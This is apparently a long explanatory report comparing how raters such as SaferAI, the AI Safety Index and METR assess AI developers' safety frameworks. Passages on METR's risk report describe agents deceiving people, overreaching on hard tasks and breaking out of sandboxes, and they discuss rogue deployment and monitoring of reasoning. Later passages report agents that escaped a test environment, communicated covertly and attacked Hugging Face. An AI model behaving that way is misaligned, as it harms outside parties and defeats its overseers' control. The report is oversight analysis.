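The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, reports more broadly that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing conditions about competitors. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) summarized this by saying that companies had "quietly backed away". That describes Anthropic poorly, because the company announced the change and defended it at length.

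The evidence differs by company:

- **Anthropic.** Its own texts support the claim. The unconditional pause is gone, and a conditional delay remains.
- **Google DeepMind.** The provision on competitors gives it a new ground for deploying a model, which supports "weakened" more than "voided". In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting both deployment and development in its framework.
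- **OpenAI.** METR found both conditions here too. Stelling and colleagues did catch OpenAI dropping a promise, but it concerned a dedicated workstream for identifying new kinds of risk.
- **Meta.** METR again found both conditions. The word "uniquely" does make Meta's threshold depend on what other models can do, but that alone doesn't show that Meta once promised more.

The Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat from commitments to pause, while its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta concern other matters. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, so Anthropic or Google DeepMind may have changed its framework after METR's catalogue appeared. Anyone relying on the claim that these two companies retreated should first compare the old and new wording.

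The Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each still endorse having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but neither offered to do so first. Both would require several well-resourced companies, including ones in the United States and China, to stop simultaneously on verifiable terms.

### Telling learning from retreat

A developer that finds one of its own rules useless should change it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a looser text may reflect such a change, and that the company's internal practice may have stayed the same or even improved. But a developer may remove a specific promise either because it learned that the promise was useless or because it is backing away from its commitments. Without the developer's reasons, an outsider has little more than the wording and timing of the edit to judge by.

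Anthropic keeps a change log, which makes its revisions easier to judge. These are some of the entries, with the direction of each change added.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing after six months of accumulated improvements, previously three | The shorter cycle favored frequent tests over better ones | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels | Looser |
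| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees adds little to the relevant risks | Looser |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the log | Firmer |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees see fully unredacted risk reports, previously all regular-clearance staff | Some material is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company | Looser |
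| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public risk report | None in the log, but its previous report already did so | Firmer |

The reason for less frequent testing is plausible, and one could check it by seeing whether the tests improved. The May 2025 change deserves more suspicion because Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard in the same month that it first had to apply level 3. The model was Claude Opus 4, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The stated reason may still be sound, but Anthropic should expect outsiders to want more than its own explanation.

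Companies also choose what their logs include, so a log can omit important changes. Williams and Freund trace the clause on competitors to the 2023 policy, where it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 extended it to any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. This was arguably the largest loosening before 2026, yet it doesn't appear in Anthropic's log of that version's "most notable changes". For version 3.0, the log has only a short note describing it as a comprehensive rewrite and a link to the published reasons. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, with no explanation in the policy itself.

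SB 53 and the EU's Code now require developers to explain such changes, but the xAI and Google DeepMind revisions came before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic addresses its legal duties mainly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Someone who tracks only the Responsible Scaling Policy could therefore miss changes to the commitments most likely to carry penalties.

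### How quickly a comparison goes out of date

Anthropic replaced the policy quoted in METR's latest catalogue eleven weeks after the catalogue appeared. The catalogue's passages on testing and on when Anthropic will halt are now out of date. Anthropic replaced the old triggers for testing with a risk report every three to six months and extra analyses for significantly more capable models.

SaferAI's scores have the same problem. Anthropic scored highest of the twelve developers, at 34%, but has since rewritten the framework that SaferAI assessed. It also scored 90% on sharing information with governments and peers, partly for a promise to notify the US government when a model needs more than level 2 protection. The governance commitments in version 3.4 don't include that promise. SaferAI also scored a hypothetical framework that combines every developer's best provisions, and that score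 may now rest partly on provisions that no developer still has.

Anthropic's entry is probably not the only outdated one. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also been publishing and updating fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

METR's index lists all nine versions of Anthropic's policy with their dates, so a researcher can find the old text and rescore only the passages that changed. Stelling and colleagues used this method when frameworks changed during their study. The method works well for edits to individual sentences, but less well for a rewrite like version 3.0. In that version, Anthropic moved many of its concrete safety goals into a separate roadmap and its risk assessments into periodic reports. SaferAI does not score either kind of document.

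## Rankings based on wider public evidence

Some raters also consider documents like Anthropic's roadmap and risk reports, along with test results, lawsuits, news reports and companies' answers to surveys. The main ranking of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the fourth edition, from July 2026, the institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators, only four of which concern the safety framework. Another rater, GuideLight AI Standards, graded five developers in August 2026.

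### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute sorts its indicators into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on public safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the published framework handles risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance |
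| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, monitoring of models used internally, safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy, treatment of staff who speak up |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary pledges, incident reports, stance on regulation |

Under risk assessment, reviewers give credit only for tests a company has carried out, not for tests its framework says it will do. Some other indicators measure a company's opinions more than its practices. Under information sharing, for example, a company gains credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to sign the statement and still test its models carefully.

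The institute chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are, using a public leaderboard, and makes sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The Index therefore omits seven of the twelve developers with frameworks, including Microsoft, Amazon and G42, and four of the nine companies it covers have no framework.

Companies can respond through a 35-question survey, which the institute emailed on 20 April 2026. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing. Others cover outside testing, models that staff use before release, and whether the company has financial ties to its outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and the institute published their answers.

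Seven outside experts then graded the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score, so a company's framework makes up a sixth of its score.

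This method lets experts give more weight to what they think matters most, but it makes the grades hard to check. The institute publishes the evidence and some of the reviewers' comments but keeps individual grades confidential. A reader who sees a C can't tell whether every reviewer gave a C or half gave a B and half a D.

### The grades

The overall scores below use the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0. The earlier framework grades come from the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition.

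| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Frameworks, December 2025 | Frameworks, July 2026 | Has a framework | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | No | No |
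| xAI | F (0.65) | D+ | D | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | No | No |

Small differences in this table mean very little. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, and the institute still calls it a C+ in one place in its text. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points. Meta's rise from sixth to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh are larger changes and more informative.

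Anthropic's framework grade rose in the same period that the company dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. One reviewer wrote that this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel as a whole still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. Reviewers credited its definitions, thresholds and threat modeling, its named officer responsible for the policy, and its outside reviews. Because the reviewers set their own weights, a more detailed framework could earn a higher grade even with a weaker commitment to pause.

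The panel mainly criticized the other frameworks for leaving it unclear who can stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and reviewers could not find a clear decision-maker at Google DeepMind, though they liked that it ties its security measures to RAND's levels. They praised Meta's threat modeling but found it weak on chemical and biological risks, and noted that Meta's board has no stated power over deployment. In xAI's framework they found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

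Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has one. Reviewers gave them a little credit for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. Their grade is just one step below that of xAI, which has a framework, so even the grades in this domain partly reflect other evidence.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman created an earlier scorecard, AI Lab Watch, by himself. He explained in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) that he had no funding and no affiliation with any organization. He listed actions that companies could take to make AI safer and used public information to score the companies on them.

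Stein-Perlman's (2025) scores varied a lot by subject. In a version from July 2025, Anthropic got 35% for sharing information about risks, OpenAI 32%, Google DeepMind 13% and Meta 0%. On planning for dangerous abilities that might arrive soon, Google DeepMind came first with 26%, Anthropic got 14%, and OpenAI and Meta got 0%.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were much better than nothing, and that he saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He later wrote in a notice on the home page that he had stopped maintaining the site as of September 2025 and might return to it or hand it to someone else. The Future of Life Institute still uses his list of companies' safety research and has added newer work to it.

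### Why raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch scored Meta at 5% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The table also includes SaferAI's first ratings and two editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The 2025 grades come from the index's July edition.

| Rating | Evidence it counts | Meta | Google DeepMind |
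|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 | All public documents | Half of Google DeepMind's score | Twice Meta's score |
| SaferAI, later study | Text of the framework | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | Public information on what companies do | 5% | 20% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2025, overall | Public information and survey answers | D (1.06) | C- (1.76) |
| AI Safety Index, July 2025, frameworks only | Mainly the framework | D+ | D+ |
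| AI Safety Index, July 2026, overall | Public information and survey answers | D+ (1.32) | C (2.01) |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026, frameworks only | Mainly the framework | C- | C |

Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in which evidence raters count. They count only what a developer commits to in its framework, and Meta's framework is fairly explicit in places. It sets out concrete scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which earned Meta 41% on risk modeling, the highest score of the twelve developers. Meta also made more detailed commitments to monitor its models after release. Google DeepMind lost marks for discretionary wording, and its safety research and model cards could not offset this because SaferAI does not count them. Other raters do count this evidence, and Google DeepMind has much more of it.

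SaferAI's earlier ratings support this explanation. In its first round, which covered more than frameworks, Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Meta moved ahead in the next round, which covered only frameworks. Semafor presents this as Meta gaining ground, and some of the gain was surely real, because Meta published its framework between the two rounds. But SaferAI also stopped counting the kinds of evidence that favored Google DeepMind, so one can't tell how much each change contributed.

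A small difference in grading could reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study. SaferAI averages four equally weighted dimensions, and about four more points in any one of them would put Google DeepMind ahead. Two careful graders could easily differ by that much. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree more about how far apart the companies are. SaferAI scored them almost equally, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score.

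Different evidence explains most of the gap between the rankings, but judgment and timing matter too. In the July 2025 Index, Google DeepMind was well ahead overall, but the two companies tied when reviewers graded only their frameworks. Different evidence explains the July 2026 result less well, because SaferAI gave the institute its indicators and the evidence behind its ratings, and the panel still put Google DeepMind's framework slightly ahead. The reviewers weighed this material in their own way, and both companies had updated their frameworks since the versions in SaferAI's study.

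SaferAI and the institute's panel graded five developers in common, and their rankings of those developers' frameworks differ only in third and fourth place. Both put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last.

SaferAI's score is more useful to someone who wants to know what a developer has committed to do, such as a regulator enforcing SB 53. A job applicant or investor who wants to know how seriously a company takes safety would learn more from the Index.

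### Grok 4 and its missing model card

Wider public evidence can also show whether a company kept its promises. xAI's release of Grok 4 is a well-documented case, although the breach is less clear than it first seems.

xAI missed its own deadline for finalizing its draft framework, as Wiggers reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025), and still had only the draft when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. A week or so later, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had disclosed no safety testing for Grok 4 or for earlier versions of the model, and that the company had not answered questions about whether a system card existed. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. It came out together with the final framework and was the company's first model card, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

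Stelling and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow a framework. But the draft (xAI, 2025) described procedures that "could be used" to manage risk and discussed public transparency as one of several "potential ways" to address it. That wording is a weak basis for accusing xAI of breaking a promise, and the Seoul commitments are a stronger one. Fortune points out that xAI agreed in Seoul to disclose what its models can do and to be open about its risk assessments, but did neither in a model card for Grok 4 for more than a month after the launch.

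The missing card shows that xAI had not published its results, but not whether it had tested the model. A company that tested thoroughly and published late would have looked the same from outside as one that started testing after the criticism.

xAI's later record is mixed. It published xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the following April. The April card covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation and says that xAI assessed them under its framework. But the trade outlet Forkast reported that Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026 without a model card or any safety benchmarks. If that is right, the omission could matter more than the one in 2025. By then, SB 53's duty to publish risk-assessment summaries at release had taken effect. The report on its own doesn't establish a violation, since xAI could have published the information in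 another form or soon afterwards.

Other companies have published system cards late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Outsiders can see that the card is missing, but whether that breaks a promise depends on whether the model counts as a frontier model, which OpenAI decides itself.

A developer can also keep a commitment that has little value. In its final framework, xAI said it would accept the risk of deploying a model that lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. AI Lab Watch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. xAI could comply perfectly, publishing a MASK score under the limit for every model, and the public would still learn very little about the danger.

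### Checking promises across companies

In February 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, rated companies across the industry on how well they had met the Seoul commitments. It concluded that they had fallen short, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. It did find strengths, such as the attention that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pay to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most of the rating concerns whether companies published a policy and what the policy says. That is a fair test, because publishing was the first thing they had promised at Seoul, but it doesn't check whether companies keep the promises in their policies.

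Longterm Wiki's *Lab Behavior & Industry* gives a broader figure of 53% average compliance with voluntary commitments. This figure deserves little weight until readers know which commitments it covers and how compliance was judged. An average can also mislead because a company could score well by doing only easy things, such as signing a pledge, while skipping much harder ones, such as protecting model weights.

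The AI Safety Index's most useful comparison of promises and conduct concerns whistleblowing. The institute has separate indicators for whether a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta, for example, had a reasonable policy but had enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

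Raters can compare how companies treat employees who criticize them because mistreated employees sometimes sue or talk to journalists. A skipped safety test has no victim to complain about it, and often only a few staff know it was skipped. Public evidence is therefore much more likely to reveal that a company silences critics than that it tests inadequately.

### Credit for unpublished work

Companies object that these ratings miss much of their safety work. Semafor reported that when SaferAI released its 2025 ratings, Google DeepMind told TIME that the ratings did not take all of its safety efforts into account. The complaint could refer to work that Google DeepMind has published outside its framework or to work it has not published, and raters respond differently to each.

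Stelling and colleagues argue that a published paper may describe something a company did once and then dropped. For instance, Anthropic described a kind of open-ended testing in 2022, but if its framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether it continues. They add that counting every publication would favor large companies, which publish more. These are good reasons to score frameworks separately, but they don't make the scores a measure of a company's overall safety, and Stelling and colleagues don't claim that they do.

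On unpublished work, they reply that they chose practices developers ought to document publicly. They think a company that wants credit should publish the practice so that outsiders can rely on it and notice if it disappears. This argument is persuasive for matters such as who can halt a release, but less so for security, where a full description could help an attacker. The Future of Life Institute leaves the protection of model weights out of its grades because companies rarely disclose it.

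The institute's survey lets companies get credit for some unpublished work, and more of them have started to use it. In December 2025, Meta was the only one of the five American companies that had not responded, according to Tech Brew (2025). In 2026 Meta responded and xAI did not, and Meta moved into the upper half of the ranking while xAI fell into the lower half. Responding probably helped Meta a little, since taking part is itself an indicator and the answers fill gaps elsewhere, but it can't explain most of the change. Meta had also published a more detailed framework, and reviewers criticized xAI over reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of minors.

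*Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story carried by NDTV, reports a different objection from Mistral, which came last. The company told the news agency that the Index does not suit how it develops models. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, and some indicators do fit such models poorly, because a developer can't monitor or filter a model that runs on someone else's computer. But Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a framework and has not done so, and it could write one while still releasing models this way. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without a response.

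The institute can't verify survey answers, so it has to assume that companies are telling the truth. Honest answers can also count against a company. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used its model widely before outside testing was complete, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess those risks before such use. No other company explained how its outside testing relates to internal use, so reviewers had no comparable disclosure to hold against any of them.

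## A four-company assessment with private access

The Future of Life Institute has to trust companies' survey answers. METR got more direct evidence in early 2026, when four companies agreed to share unreleased models and confidential information with it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, for instance by writing and running code.

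METR investigated whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have kept a large one hidden or running if the company had seriously tried to find it or shut it down.

### How METR ran the assessment

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the original plan to assess each company as a whole and then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Evaluators more often study a single model just before its release. That approach can miss risks from a model that staff use for months before its release, or that the company never releases.

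The pilot followed these steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
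4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them the draft as notice and made minor edits in response to comments, either for accuracy or to add information. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on negotiating the pilot agreements, says the public report is over 300 pages long.

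METR organized its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence on means included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to figuring out how to mimic sunlight. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth.

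To assess motive, METR collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or gone beyond what their users intended. The incidents came from public documents, METR's own tests, and private reports from the companies. Agents routinely deceived or overreached on hard tasks to finish them or appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. To assess opportunity, METR examined the safeguards that might stop an agent from succeeding.

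### One conclusion for all four companies

METR names the four participants but pools its findings into one conclusion about the companies' internal agents. METR says it "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons" between the companies on capabilities or safety. The main conclusion therefore doesn't show whether Meta's agents worried METR more than Google's. The private reports may well contain that information, but each company received only a report on itself.

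Pooling the findings is frustrating, since METR had much better evidence for comparing the companies than SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute did. There is a reasonable case for it, though. The companies themselves reported some of the incidents, so in a ranking the most candid company could have placed lower for its candor. Companies would probably also have been less willing to join a pilot that might rank them last.

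METR assessed the risk directly and did not set out to check whether any company had followed its own safety framework. A company could keep every promise in its framework and still run agents capable of a rogue deployment if the framework includes little about internal use. Another could break a promise by publishing a test result late, even though its agents posed almost no danger.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, offers one argument for assessing risk first. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify cleanly. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, than check such claims. Her argument is strong for a claim such as "our safeguards are adequate", but weaker for a promise to test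 a model every three months, which an outsider with the right records could check today.

### What private access revealed

The clearest example of what METR could learn only from private evidence is how the companies' best models reason. A typical language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. To work through a long problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so people can read much of its reasoning. But a developer could design a model that carries a long line of reasoning forward internally, as numbers nobody can read.

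The four companies gave METR information about their models' architectures. From this, METR concluded that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them out. METR treats this as crucial evidence that overseers can learn something by reading a model's reasoning.

Comparing published frameworks could not have established this. A developer might promise in its framework to monitor its models' reasoning, and SaferAI could credit that promise, but neither the promise nor the score would show whether the important reasoning appears in the text. Companies also closely guard the architecture of their leading models. Anthropic may redact certain architecture details even under the broader access it granted METR in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

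Even with private access, METR still had to take the companies' word that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. This matters because a model trained that way might write reasoning that has little to do with how it reached its answer. METR could, however, compare the companies' statements with its own experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be.

### What the companies controlled

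METR discloses that participation was voluntary and that a company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started the pilot and dropped out, or why.

Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it calls subjective. It adds that some "interesting pieces of color" were removed without a note. At the start of the report, METR says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can't check that statement, so relying on it means trusting METR's judgment.

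METR openly says that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This influenced both the silent exit option and its "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One reader commented below the online summary that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation, which is probably true of a voluntary scheme. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, as its *Featured Research* explains, but it does receive model access and tokens (credit for running models) from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A company that dislikes a report can still decline to take part next time.

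The report's most serious limit is that it does not cover eight of the twelve developers with safety frameworks, including Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It also covers no Chinese developers. Companies that let outsiders examine their unreleased models are probably more careful than average, so it would be a mistake to extend METR's partly reassuring conclusion to the rest of the industry.

METR would struggle to assess many more companies even if they all volunteered. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it had trouble hiring enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A company deciding whether to share its secrets also has good reason to ask how METR would protect them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed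 within the organization. METR (2026) later disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March and had probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

### The repeat planned for late 2026

METR "tentatively" planned to run a similar process in late 2026, but no second edition appears to have come out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports tests of public models, which is a different exercise from the pilot. METR's other work since the pilot has examined one company at a time, on terms that vary a good deal.

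CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of a review that METR carried out at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a document that Anthropic had written. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal evidence. The table compares these arrangements with the pilot.

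| Assessment | What METR could see | What the company controlled | What METR could disclose about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February–March 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Release of its own non-public information | Any that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Redaction of sensitive information | Nothing independently |
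| Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redaction of any part, and a veto over publication | METR reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| Anthropic on the speed of its research, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

The terms did not improve steadily after the pilot. The later OpenAI review left METR less free to tell readers what was missing. Anthropic had a veto over the October review but never used it, so the formal terms need to be read alongside what happened. Jurkovic and her co-authors had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

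METR can learn much more from a single company, as its November assessment shows. METR studied Anthropic's data for about 11 weeks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

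METR used the same access to examine Anthropic's August statement about one of its own thresholds, that its models had not yet sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, and KSL quotes its view that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", which someone grading only that version could not have noticed.

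However, METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. If METR is right about the danger of acceleration, there is some reason to keep such details from rivals. But the redactions also suit Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't judge how much of the missing evidence would help a rival.

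Under the demanding standard Cotra proposes, investigators would publish enough evidence for readers to interpret it themselves, which would also let other scientists tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. METR acknowledges that the November assessment falls well short of this. By METR's account, the pilot did better because the companies removed little that affected its conclusions, but it covered a period when METR had less access to each company.

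### The summer incidents as a test of the comparisons

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Business Standard reports that the agents found an unauthorized way to communicate, and that hundreds eventually joined the attack, which lasted several days. Cotra describes the attack as part of a "recent wave of misalignment incidents", after which OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

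Developers promise in their frameworks to test models in order to find dangers before they cause harm, but in this case the test itself caused the harm. This raises the question of whether each comparison would have led a careful reader to examine containment, the measures that keep a model under test away from outside systems. The answers below are this report's inferences from the published criteria, not conclusions by METR or SaferAI.

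None of METR's nine elements is about containment, which means keeping a test from affecting anyone else. Weight security is about keeping intruders out, and deployment safeguards are about what a released model will do for its users. METR's 2024 summary describes testing during training and before and after deployment, but it does not list containing those tests as an element. An attentive reader might still find the subject in one of the passages METR quotes.

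Capability elicitation makes containment more important, because a developer that does it well runs its most capable model in its least restrained form. METR would count elicitation as an element without checking how the developer contains the model.

SaferAI's criteria might have brought a reader somewhat closer. Developers scored poorly on looking for unknown risks, which gave readers good reason to expect surprises, but the scores were too general to lead anyone to inspect a test environment. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasoning for all 780 combinations of developer and criterion, so a reader who already had the question in mind could have searched there for an answer. Nuclear engineers, whose practices influenced the criteria, have good reason to treat a test as a hazard because the Chernobyl disaster began during one.

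The AI Safety Index would have helped little. The Future of Life Institute can count serious incidents only after they happen, and it had stopped collecting evidence for the 2026 edition before the attack. A company could also score well on the index's risk assessment indicators while running its tests in a leaky environment.

The Frontier Risk Report came closest to anticipating the attack, because METR had looked at how agents behave. METR found that agents routinely overreached or deceived when a task was hard, and its examples of overreach included breaking out of isolated environments and using security flaws to reach the internet. A reader in May therefore had a specific reason to ask what would happen if a developer gave many capable agents a hard test. METR did not predict the attack, and its main question was about agents working inside companies, but it had identified the relevant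 behavior months earlier.

The attack happened months after the assessment window closed, and METR had warned that agents would become more capable quickly, so the attack doesn't show that METR was wrong to consider robust rogue deployments out of reach in March. But it shows how soon a conclusion about one month can become outdated, which makes the lack of a second edition matter more.

This test is somewhat unfair to everyone, since it is easy to name the missing criterion after an accident. But the criterion would be simple to add. METR could search each framework for a commitment to isolate models during tests, and SaferAI could grade how specific that commitment is. Checking whether the isolation works would require access to the test environment.

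Evaluation organizations also run capable models, so the same question applies to them. In August, METR reported that it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations, and it promised a more detailed update.

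## Whether comparison leads to compliance auditing

In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data to judge whether the company had crossed one of its own thresholds. This is probably the closest any evaluation organization has come to checking a developer against its framework. METR staff member Ajeya Cotra made a stronger claim, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy looks already crossed.

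Neither judgment shows that Anthropic broke a promise. A company can cross a threshold and still comply fully if it then does what its framework requires. Determining whether Anthropic did so would take a compliance audit, in which an independent auditor establishes what the framework required at that point, examines internal evidence, and concludes whether the developer complied.

### What a compliance audit needs

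An auditor needs a rule that a company can break. "We will test every model before release" is such a rule, because releasing one untested model would violate it.

The auditor also needs records that the company made for its own purposes, such as training logs, dated test results and minutes of release decisions. If the company chooses which records to hand over, it can leave out those of a model it did not test. It is therefore often harder to check that a list of models is complete than to check any single model on it.

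An evaluator's independence from a company depends partly on financial ties and partly on past work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it reviews safety controls it helped design. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may perform them, but accountants have long applied the same principle.

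Auditors should also state how confident they are. Accountants distinguish "reasonable assurance", where they have tested enough to say that a company complied, from "limited assurance", where they say only that nothing they saw suggests otherwise. Without knowing which applies, readers can't tell how thoroughly the auditor checked.

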